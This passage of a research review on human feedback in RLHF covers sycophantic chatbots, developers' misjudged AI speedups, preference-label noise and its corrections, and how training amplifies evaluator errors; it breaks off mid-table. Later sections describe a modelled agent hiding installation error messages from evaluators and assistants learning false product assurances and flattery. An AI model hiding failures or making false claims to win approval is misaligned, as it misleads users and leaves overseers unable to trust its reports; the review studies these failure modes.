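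*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters every other day, or used no chatbot. After each session, users of the flattering chatbot rated the conversation as more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to act on the advice than users of the other two. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent about as much time with others as before and felt no better understood by them.

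The difference of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the measure only as exploratory. Still, an evaluator who rated a single session could not have seen it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots unlabeled, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. Many people who prefer flattery may therefore be accurately reporting what they enjoy, without having predicted its effects.

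Pleasant conversations can also have no lasting benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which some chatbots sought a personal relationship with the user and others avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved users' mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the others did, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and users' psychosocial health did not improve.

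In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to study whether people act on AI advice and whether it helps them. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being just after the conversation and again two weeks later. The paper's summary reports no significant long-term difference in well-being between this group and people who had a casual conversation instead.

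People who follow advice presumably expect it to help, so this result is weak evidence that many of them expected too much. The evidence is weak because good advice about a sore knee may fix the knee without changing how someone feels about life as a whole.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations between ordinary users and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. They called this disempowerment potential and had Claude models rate its severity. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, had severe potential to leave users with false beliefs.

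Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, moral judgments or decisions. These conversations did not necessarily cause harm, however, and a person who asks for a direct answer and gets one has good reason to be pleased.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that something had gone wrong. Some users had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, yet their conversations got more approval than average. Other users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and their conversations got much less approval than average.

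The contrast suggests that ratings fall when people recognise a bad result, but part of the contrast comes from how the researchers found these cases. They identified harmful actions largely through expressions of regret, and people who regret an action are unlikely to rate the conversation highly. They identified false beliefs through signs that the user had accepted them, and a user who accepts a belief will probably approve of the AI that confirmed it. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer.

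Anthropic's reward model showed less of a preference for disempowering answers than the thumbs data. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which seems to have removed much of the preference for disempowering ones without reversing it.

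### How fast developers thought they were

The value of personal advice is difficult to judge even in hindsight, but time is easy to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared how software developers expected AI to affect the time they spent on tasks with its actual effect (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the study, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

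| | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast with AI | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result with AI | 119 minutes |

Economists forecast 61 minutes and machine learning experts 62, both further off than the developers' forecast. The developers' estimate barely improved with experience, even though they had recorded their own times. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

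The developers were wrong about how AI would change the time a task took, but they were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The slowdown estimate is uncertain and out of date. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and the developers used tools from early 2025 on code they knew very well. METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating the speedup much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down.

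METR (2026) ran a second study with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers returning from the earlier study and 4% less among new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. In a later survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the survey didn't measure how long their work took. AI almost certainly helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but how accurately they now estimate that help is unknown.

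People also sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with one of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelancers wrote a small self-contained program. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. But the review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found that studies of perceived productivity are more favourable to coding assistants than studies with objective measures. Some of that difference may arise because a job can feel easier without being faster.

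### Which errors lean and which persist

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on the question the person had to answer. So does whether the outcome corrects it.

| What people judged | Direction of error | After the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a particular coding task | Probably mostly random | A record of the time corrects it |
| Effect of their housing on their happiness | Too large for both good and bad housing | The measured effect almost disappeared |
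| Time saved by AI on familiar code in early 2025 | Too favourable | Persisted |
| A personal message written by AI | Too favourable in the cases found | Some users regretted sending it |
| A false belief confirmed by AI | Too favourable | Most users kept the belief |

Hindsight helps when people can recognise a bad result and connect it with the advice. The user who regretted a message could do both. The developers had nothing to compare their results with, and many users with false beliefs interpreted what happened next through those beliefs. The men in the cold-water experiment could compare two results they had felt themselves, but they did not remember most of the difference.

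The evidence for a systematic bias is strongest for flattery, because it comes from randomised experiments as well as OpenAI's experience. The evidence linking ratings to later harm is weaker, because few of the chatbot studies connect a person's rating of an answer with its outcome. Liang and colleagues did so for 200 people in a shopping study. The chatbot studies also mostly leave aside the errors that RLHF can create by making a model better at misleading its evaluators.

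On-the-spot ratings are most reliable when the evaluator can already see or feel what matters. A person who says a chatbot made them feel understood is reporting a present feeling, and later events can't make that report false. People can also judge which of two familiar tasks is longer, or which of two houses is nicer, even when they misjudge how much the difference will matter to them. Complaints may be more informative than praise, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI noted, while a satisfied user may not have acted on the advice yet.

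## What random labelling errors do to the learned reward

Most research on noisy preference data assumes random labelling errors, such as misclicks. These do less damage than systematic forecasting errors, but they still shrink large differences in reward more than small ones. When consequences are harder to judge than style, random errors also make the learned reward favour style, even if no evaluator is biased.

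### A uniform flip rate

Let p be the probability that evaluators would prefer answer A to answer B if they made no errors. It is usually below 1, because people have different tastes and some choices are close. The flip rate η is the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the one the evaluator would hold without error. If η is the same for every pair, A wins in the data with probability

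q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

That is, A wins if the evaluator prefers A and the label is right, or if the evaluator prefers B and the label is wrong. With enough data, the reward model learns to predict q, so the margin it learns is ln(q / (1 − q)) instead of ln(p / (1 − p)). A flip rate of 0.2 has these effects:

| True probability p | Observed probability q | True margin | Learned margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
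| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.80 | unlimited | 1.39 |

As long as η is below 0.5, a larger p always gives a larger q, so the better answer still wins more often. But when η = 0.2, a slight preference keeps about 60% of its margin, while a near-certain one keeps less than 30%. The fitted margin can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, however strong the preference.

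Flips shrink large margins by a greater proportion than small ones, so they distort the learned reward most where one answer is far worse than the other. Developers can't correct this by lowering β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy depends only on r/β, so changing β rescales every margin by the same factor. Suppose A is safe advice about a drug dose, B is dangerous advice, and the starting policy is equally likely to give either. With β = 1, a margin of 4.60 makes the trained policy 99 times as likely to give A as B. If flips shrink that margin to 1.35, the policy is less than 4 times as likely to give A as B.

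Flips also make the choices inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B by a true margin of 2.20 and B beats C by the same amount, so A beats C by 4.40. At a flip rate of 0.2, the choices imply margins of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No three rewards can produce these margins, because the margin between A and C would have to equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.10. The fitted reward is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

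Developers can recover some of this information by asking evaluators how strong their preferences are. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) show a labeller two comparisons and ask which preference is stronger. Training then uses the margin of the weaker preference as a minimum for the margin of the stronger one. When they derived these judgments from existing quality scores, one version of the method predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative. When a language model made the judgments, the method improved the trained model's answers but not its accuracy at predicting preferences. The method is unlikely to help much with unforeseen consequences, since an evaluator who doesn't know about a dangerous side effect has no reason to report a strong preference.

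### How noisy preference data are

Published estimates of noise vary widely. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the usual rate at 20 to 40%, counting a preference as noisy if it disagrees with a reference such as expert judgment. It cites a range of 19 to 37% for crowd workers on one benchmark.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets:

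| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share of labels flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures probably overstate the flip rate. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons in its training set, so they probably treated each answer as a separate sample labelled good or bad. An average answer that beat a poor one could then look mislabelled even though the evaluator chose correctly.

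Disagreement between people and language models gives another rough guide to label noise. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices matched the human labels 74.7% of the time on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. They had people correct the labels most likely to be wrong, used a reward model to relabel the whole dataset, and trained a policy on the result. That policy beat its starting model in 58.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, against 55.7% for a policy trained on the original human labels. This suggests that some of the human labels were noise, although the relabelled data may also have been easier to learn from because one model labelled it all by the same standard.

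The same person can also give different answers at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that typical annotators routinely give similar items scores at least 15 points apart. Some of this inconsistency is not error, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will change their answers when two options are nearly equal.

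Like the agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors, none of these measures would reveal an error that all the evaluators share.

Gao and colleagues also made an early measurement of how much label noise harms training. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true preference, corrupted its labels and trained a much smaller language model on them. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, training improved the model overall.

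The formula for q helps explain why the damage accelerates. Flips multiply the distance between p and 0.5 by 1 − 2η, which is 0.4 at a flip rate of 30% and 0.2 at 40%. Detecting a signal half as strong takes about four times as much data, but Gao and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed.

### When consequences are harder to judge than style

So far we have assumed that every pair has the same flip rate. This is unlikely when labellers can see some qualities on the page but others depend on the future. The following calculation illustrates this with made-up numbers.

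Suppose an evaluator perceives the value of each answer as its true value plus a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation s, and picks whichever answer seems better. The difference between two perceived values has a standard deviation of s√2. If the true difference is d, the evaluator picks the better answer with probability

Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

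In one kind of pair, the answers are equally well written, but following one leads to a result worth 2 units more. The evaluator finds this difference hard to foresee, so s is 4. In another kind, both answers give the same advice, but one is better written, which is worth 1 unit. The evaluator can easily see this difference, so s is 0.5.

| Advantage of the better answer | True value | s | Chance of picking it | Learned margin |
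| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequences | 2 | 4 | 64% | 0.57 |
| Style | 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 2.46 |

The errors average out to zero, so this evaluator is unbiased. Yet the learned reward for better style is more than four times the learned reward for better consequences, even though the better consequences are worth twice as much. If a reward model learns from both kinds of pair and adds the two rewards, it will score a polished answer with worse consequences above a plain answer with better ones.

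Direct comparisons between those two answers would favour the plain one. It is worth 1 unit more overall, so with s = 4 the evaluator would pick it 57% of the time, which implies a margin of 0.28 in its favour. But the other pairs imply a margin of 1.89 in favour of the polished answer, so the final ranking depends on the mix of pairs that developers collect.

Gao and colleagues also simulated Gaussian errors, but with the same spread for every answer. They found that three types of noise did similar harm when the overall noise rate was the same. This result doesn't cover evaluators who judge style well and consequences badly.

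Reward models often give too much weight to length, phrasing and style. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to noisy annotation combined with neural networks' tendency to rely on easy cues. The calculation shows how noise could contribute even if a network had no such tendency, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the problem arises this way.

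Random errors can't make the worse answer win most of the direct comparisons. That takes a flip rate above 0.5. With p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.7, the observed probability is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

and the margin changes from 2.20 to −0.66. Evaluators who can't check specifications could easily have such a flip rate when one answer contains a false assurance. This is a systematic forecasting error, and an average over the dataset can hide it. If a tenth of the pairs have a flip rate of 0.7 and the rest have one of 0.05, the overall rate is only 11.5%.

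### Corrections that use one flip rate

Several methods try to recover the true preferences by changing the loss. Let Δ be the learned margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser, L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) the usual loss, and ε the developer's estimate of the flip rate.

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, or cDPO, in 2023. It applies label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right:

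cDPO loss = (1 − ε)L(Δ) + εL(−Δ)

If a pair appears only once in the data, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The cDPO loss is lowest at a margin of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, and rises beyond that. This limits overfitting, but it doesn't correct for the flipped labels. With unlimited data, the flips already shrink the margins, and cDPO shrinks them again. If p = 0.9 and both η and ε are 0.2, the best margin is 0.59 under cDPO and 1.05 under uncorrected DPO, compared with a true margin of 2.20.

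Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed term instead of adding it. Their method is called rDPO:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)L(Δ) − εL(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is correct, the average of this loss over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose A wins 74 of 100 comparisons at a flip rate of 0.2. The formula counts each recorded win as 1.33 wins and subtracts 0.33 for each recorded loss. A's corrected total is 1.33 × 74 − 0.33 × 26 ≈ 90 wins out of 100, which matches the true p of 0.9.

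The correction makes the estimate less precise. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. In one test, they flipped the labels on 10,000 comparisons with a probability of 40%, then trained GPT-2 on them to write positive film reviews. rDPO scored 0.99 for positivity, the same as DPO with clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO scored 0.83.

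Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss called URM for reward models and a counterpart called UDPO for direct training of the policy:

URM loss = −log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

UDPO uses the same formula with DPO's log ratios as the margin. Apart from a constant, the loss equals −log[(1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ)], which is the log loss for the probability q at the start of this section. Christiano and colleagues (2017) allowed for random answers in a way that leads to the same loss with η = 0.05. If the flip rate is right and there is enough data, minimising this loss recovers the true margin.

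These losses differ in how strongly each pair affects training. The table gives the strength of the push towards the recorded winner when the assumed flip rate is 0.2. A negative number is a push towards the loser.

| Method | Model puts the winner 4 behind | Model puts them level | Model puts the winner 4 ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
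| rDPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| URM and UDPO | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Many of the pairs on which DPO pushes hardest are likely to be mislabelled. rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every pair, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. URM and UDPO push hardest when the model scores the recorded winner slightly below the loser, at a margin of −0.69, and push very little when it scores the winner far below.

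That is a good way to handle misclicks, but it could be a bad way to handle labels from the few evaluators who foresee a consequence the others miss. If nine evaluators believe a false assurance and a tenth checks it, the model learns to favour the assurance, and the careful evaluator's label then looks like a mistake. Pan and colleagues' method could have the same problem, because it excludes labels that contradict those of similar texts.

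### A flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of an error depends on what the evaluator is reading. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair x its own flip rate:

FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − ε_x)σ(Δ) + ε_x σ(−Δ)]

If all pairs have the same flip rate, this loss equals UDPO's up to a constant. FA-DPO estimates each pair's flip rate, ε_x, by logistic regression on the answers' lengths, the probability the language model assigns to the text, and the reward margin. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. A pair has no effect at ε_x = 0.5 and pushes the policy towards the recorded loser above that, so FA-DPO can in principle correct an error that most evaluators make.

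Wang et al. and Xu et al. both tested their methods by flipping labels in existing datasets. The figures below show how often, to the nearest percent, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those from before preference training. The two experiments used different models, data and judges, so the figures are comparable only within each half of the table.

| Method | Uniform flips: 0% | 20% | 40% | Content-dependent flips: 0% | 20% | 40% |
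| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 85 | 80 | 70 | 87 | 30 | 27 |
| cDPO | 85 | 80 | 71 | 88 | 62 | 49 |
| rDPO | 88 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 54 | 54 |
| UDPO | 91 | 90 | 86 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| FA-DPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 89 | 83 | 79 |

When every label is equally likely to be flipped, rDPO and UDPO lose little performance on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, even with 40% of the labels flipped. Xu and colleagues tested flips that depend on content, using the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia. They scored each pair from its features with a randomly chosen formula and flipped every pair above a threshold, so one recognisable group of pairs had entirely wrong labels. With only 20% of the labels flipped, DPO ended up worse than its starting model, and rDPO only slightly better. This second experiment is closer to the problem of bad forecasts.

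FA-DPO's success there depended on two favourable conditions. The errors followed the kind of formula that it fits, although Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving it only the lengths. The model also learned from the unflipped pairs what a good answer looks like, which helped expose the flipped ones. False assurances about televisions may offer neither advantage. A false claim that a set has 8K is as short and ordinary as a true one, and if evaluators believe all such claims, no other labels contradict the mistake.

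The results without added flips are the most relevant to ordinary data, but they are less clear. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO, but its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO. On the original TL;DR labels, UDPO beat DPO by 86.3% to 72.2%, but a method called IPO scored 86.5% without any correction for flips. UDPO's advantage over DPO could therefore come from a better-behaved loss rather than from removing errors.

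Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and estimate the reliability of each label separately. Their method gives full weight to most labels, gives less weight to those that conflict with the model, and reverses some of those that conflict most strongly. With 10 to 30% of labels flipped, it did better than DPO trained on clean labels with no added flips. This too suggests that such methods help in ways other than correcting errors.

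### Honest doubt and error look alike

All these corrections depend on how much disagreement is error, which the labels don't show. Suppose 74% of labels favour A. The true probability of preferring A could be 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2, 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1, or 0.74 with no flips. More evaluators would make the 74% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true preference is certain, so p is always 1 and any disagreement is error. Overestimating the flip rate is then safe, and they recommend setting it high enough to cover any noise the data might contain. This is useful when one answer is plainly better, as when evaluators compare a correct sum with an incorrect one.

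Correcting for random label flips is less useful when nobody knows what will happen. Suppose 70% of well-informed evaluators expect treatment A to work better, 30% expect B to, and every label accurately records what the evaluator thinks. The correct reward margin is 0.85. A loss that assumes a flip rate of 0.2 turns the 70% into 83% and the margin into 1.61. If it assumes a flip rate of 0.3, it treats A as certainly better and pushes the margin up without limit, which removes the justified doubt about which treatment will work better.

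A separate flip rate for each pair makes the problem harder, because most pairs have only one label. Luo and colleagues prove that if a single label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|) even when the true rewards are known, where Δ is the true margin. Flips are therefore hardest to detect in close comparisons. The test is wrong 10% of the time for a margin of 2.20 and 36% of the time for a margin of 0.57, which is close to the 50% error rate of guessing.

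A uniform correction can also make a systematic error worse. In the dataset with an average flip rate of 11.5%, the pairs with a flip rate of 0.7 had an observed probability of 0.34 and a margin of −0.66. Correcting for the average rate gives a probability of (0.34 − 0.115)/(1 − 0.23) = 0.29 and a margin of −0.88. The true margin is 2.20, so the correction moves the learned margin further in the wrong direction.

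## Why training amplifies systematic forecasting errors

Collecting more comparisons reduces random error in the learned reward, but it doesn't remove a mistaken expectation that evaluators share, because the new labels contain the same mistake.

Suppose that 70% of evaluators would choose the false assurance about the 8K television over the honest reply. With 100 comparisons, a developer would estimate a reward margin of about 0.85 in favour of the false reply, give or take 0.43. With 10,000 comparisons, the estimate would still be about 0.85, but the uncertainty would fall to 0.04, making the wrong ranking look more certain.

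Training shifts the model's mix of outputs towards those with high scores, including those that score highly by mistake. Scoring errors therefore do more harm than they would if the mix stayed the same.

### How optimisation finds the errors

The learned reward for an output can be written as

r = u + e

where u is the reward that evaluators with correct forecasts would imply, and e is the error. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β), which equals exp(u/β) · exp(e/β), and then rescales the results to add up to 1. An overestimate therefore raises an output's probability exactly as much as a real improvement of the same size. The effect also grows exponentially as β falls.

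In a hypothetical shop, no television has 8K. Of every 100 replies from the starting model, 99 correctly state this and one falsely claims that a television has 8K. An honest reply has a reward of 0. The false claim should have a reward of −1, but evaluators believe it, so its learned reward is 2.

| | False claims | Average learned reward | Average correct reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 1% | 0.02 | −0.01 |
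| Trained with β = 1 | 7% | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 36% | 0.71 | −0.36 |
| Trained with β = 0.25 | 97% | 1.94 | −0.97 |

Before training, the reward model gives the wrong score to only one reply in a hundred, so a developer who checked a few dozen would probably find nothing wrong. After the strongest training, it gives the wrong score to nearly every reply. With the correct reward, the same training would have cut false claims to about 0.02%.

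This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) applies the law to human approval, which becomes a less accurate measure of output quality once a model has been optimised for it.

A better reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because in the television shop it could predict evaluators' choices perfectly and still contain the error. Raising β would limit the damage, but it would also limit real improvements.

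A policy can raise its score through either u or e, so optimisation doesn't always favour errors. If the policy can find much better answers and evaluators recognise them, training may mostly improve its outputs. In the shop example, no product meets the buyer's needs, so an honest reply can't be improved much and a false claim is the easiest way to a higher score.

### Judging by appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened. Let s be a full sequence of events and G(s) its return, meaning the total reward it deserves. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about how likely each sequence is. The return the evaluator expects is then

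(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences. The evaluator compares two observations by these expected returns:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with expected returns as the rewards. B can be any set of probabilities, however unreasonable.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If a given sequence always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons lead the algorithm to learn

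G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

up to a constant, where O(s) is what the evaluator sees of s. G_obs measures how good the events look to the evaluator. Training then maximises its average, J_obs, when it should maximise J, the average of the true return G. DPO has the same problem.

### The hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the chip. When it tries to install CUDA, the agent can add a short instruction that discards any error messages. The evaluator reads a log of the results.

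The drivers alone are worth 1, and the drivers plus CUDA are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the error appears in the log, the total is −4. If it fails and the agent hides the error, the total is −4 − r, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes concealment. Here r is 1, so a hidden failure is worth −5.

If a log reports only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure. The apparent return is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. By hiding a failure, the agent lowers the true return from −4 to −5 but raises the apparent return from −4 to 0.4.

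The table compares the agent's options in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator is trusting. In the second, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Trusting evaluator: true return | Apparent return | Suspicious evaluator: true return | Apparent return |
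| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.7 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

With the trusting evaluator, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, although showing them is better. RLHF favors hiding until the evaluator puts the chance that a short log hides a failure at 5/(5 + r), where a short log looks as bad as a visible failure. That threshold is 83% here, so even an evaluator who suspected hidden failures in four out of five short logs would still train the agent to hide them.

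With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop before installing CUDA, because the installation will probably fail. But stopping produces a short log, which this evaluator takes as a sign of concealment. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts the installation anyway and shows the error, to avoid looking dishonest.

Making evaluators more suspicious of hidden errors doesn't always help. When CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the best policy is to stop before trying to install it, but RLHF won't select that policy however suspicious the evaluators are. If the agent tries the installation and hides any errors, the log shows either a success or the same short output as stopping, so trying always looks better to the evaluators.

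Lang and colleagues checked the 5/(5 + r) threshold by fitting rewards to a simulated evaluator's choices and calculating the best policy for each reward. The best policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly at the threshold. This confirms the mathematics for a very small problem, but it doesn't show what real evaluators believe about short logs.

### Why one of two failures must occur

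The two situations illustrate the only two ways in which this kind of training can go wrong. For any sequence of events, Lang and colleagues define

- overestimation error as max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the amount by which events look better than they are;
- underestimation error as max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the amount by which they look worse.

Averaging these over everything a policy π does gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and looks better overall. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and is worse overall, meaning it gives up real value to correct an unfairly low impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan next steps.

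The definitions imply that

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Let π* be a policy that is truly optimal and π_obs one that looks optimal, and suppose that neither is optimal by the other standard. Then π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J, which is possible only if its E⁺ − E⁻ is larger. Compared with π*, π_obs must therefore show deceptive inflation (higher E⁺ and higher J_obs), overjustification (lower E⁻ and lower J), or both.

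In the example, hiding errors from the trusting evaluator raises E⁺ from 0 to 2.7. Attempting CUDA in front of the suspicious evaluator lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. It assumes that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs and that the evaluator's beliefs are fixed. Lang and colleagues note that J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly.

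This suggests how training can make an accurate belief wrong. Suppose the starting agent rarely hides errors, so the trusting evaluator is right that only 10% of short logs conceal a failure. Training on that evaluator's labels produces an agent that always tries CUDA and hides errors, so every short log now conceals a failure. The evaluator's belief was correct for the logs they labelled but is wrong for the new agent's logs. New labels would help only if evaluators knew the agent's behaviour had changed.

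### When the unseen part is the future

The hidden error has already happened by the time the evaluator reads the log. The theorem also covers forecasts if s includes everything that happens after the judgment and the evaluator sees none of it. B then describes what the evaluator expects to happen. But in practice, unseen futures differ from hidden facts in several ways.

The most obvious is that nobody can show the evaluator the missing part, as they could with a complete log of the CUDA installation.

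An agent that hides an error has access to a fact that the evaluator lacks, but an assistant that recommends a career change may know no more than the evaluator about how it will turn out. Training can still teach the assistant to sound more certain if evaluators expect better results from confident advice. This would be deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues' definition, even though the assistant didn't conceal anything.

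Luck also makes the errors harder to measure. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, and the evaluator correctly expects 0. The evaluator overestimates the result by 10 half the time and underestimates it by 10 the other half, so E⁺ and E⁻ are both 5, even though nobody could have made a better forecast. To detect a systematic forecasting error, researchers would have to compare the expected result with the average result of similar advice, which takes many cases.

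An assistant might also overjustify by favouring advice whose benefits are easy to picture over advice with larger but less obvious benefits. For example, it might recommend a medical scan when waiting would be wiser, because an evaluator can easily imagine what the scan might find but may overlook the treatment a false alarm could lead to.

### False claims in a simulated shop

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how RLHF changes what an assistant claims, using the kind of simulated shop that the television example is based on. Each scenario offers three products, each with eight attributes, such as resolution or battery life. The user sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. The assistant also sees a table of attributes, which may have gaps.

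The experiment used three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, for 3,600 in total. Depending on the version, the assistant's table showed that the cheapest product had the requested feature, showed that it didn't, or left the entry blank. The experiment focused on the cheapest product because getting the feature at the lowest price would please the user most, so the assistant had the most to gain from falsely claiming that this product had it. Another language model judged whether each reply claimed that the product had the feature.

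The table shows how often the assistant made that claim before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

| Requested feature | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
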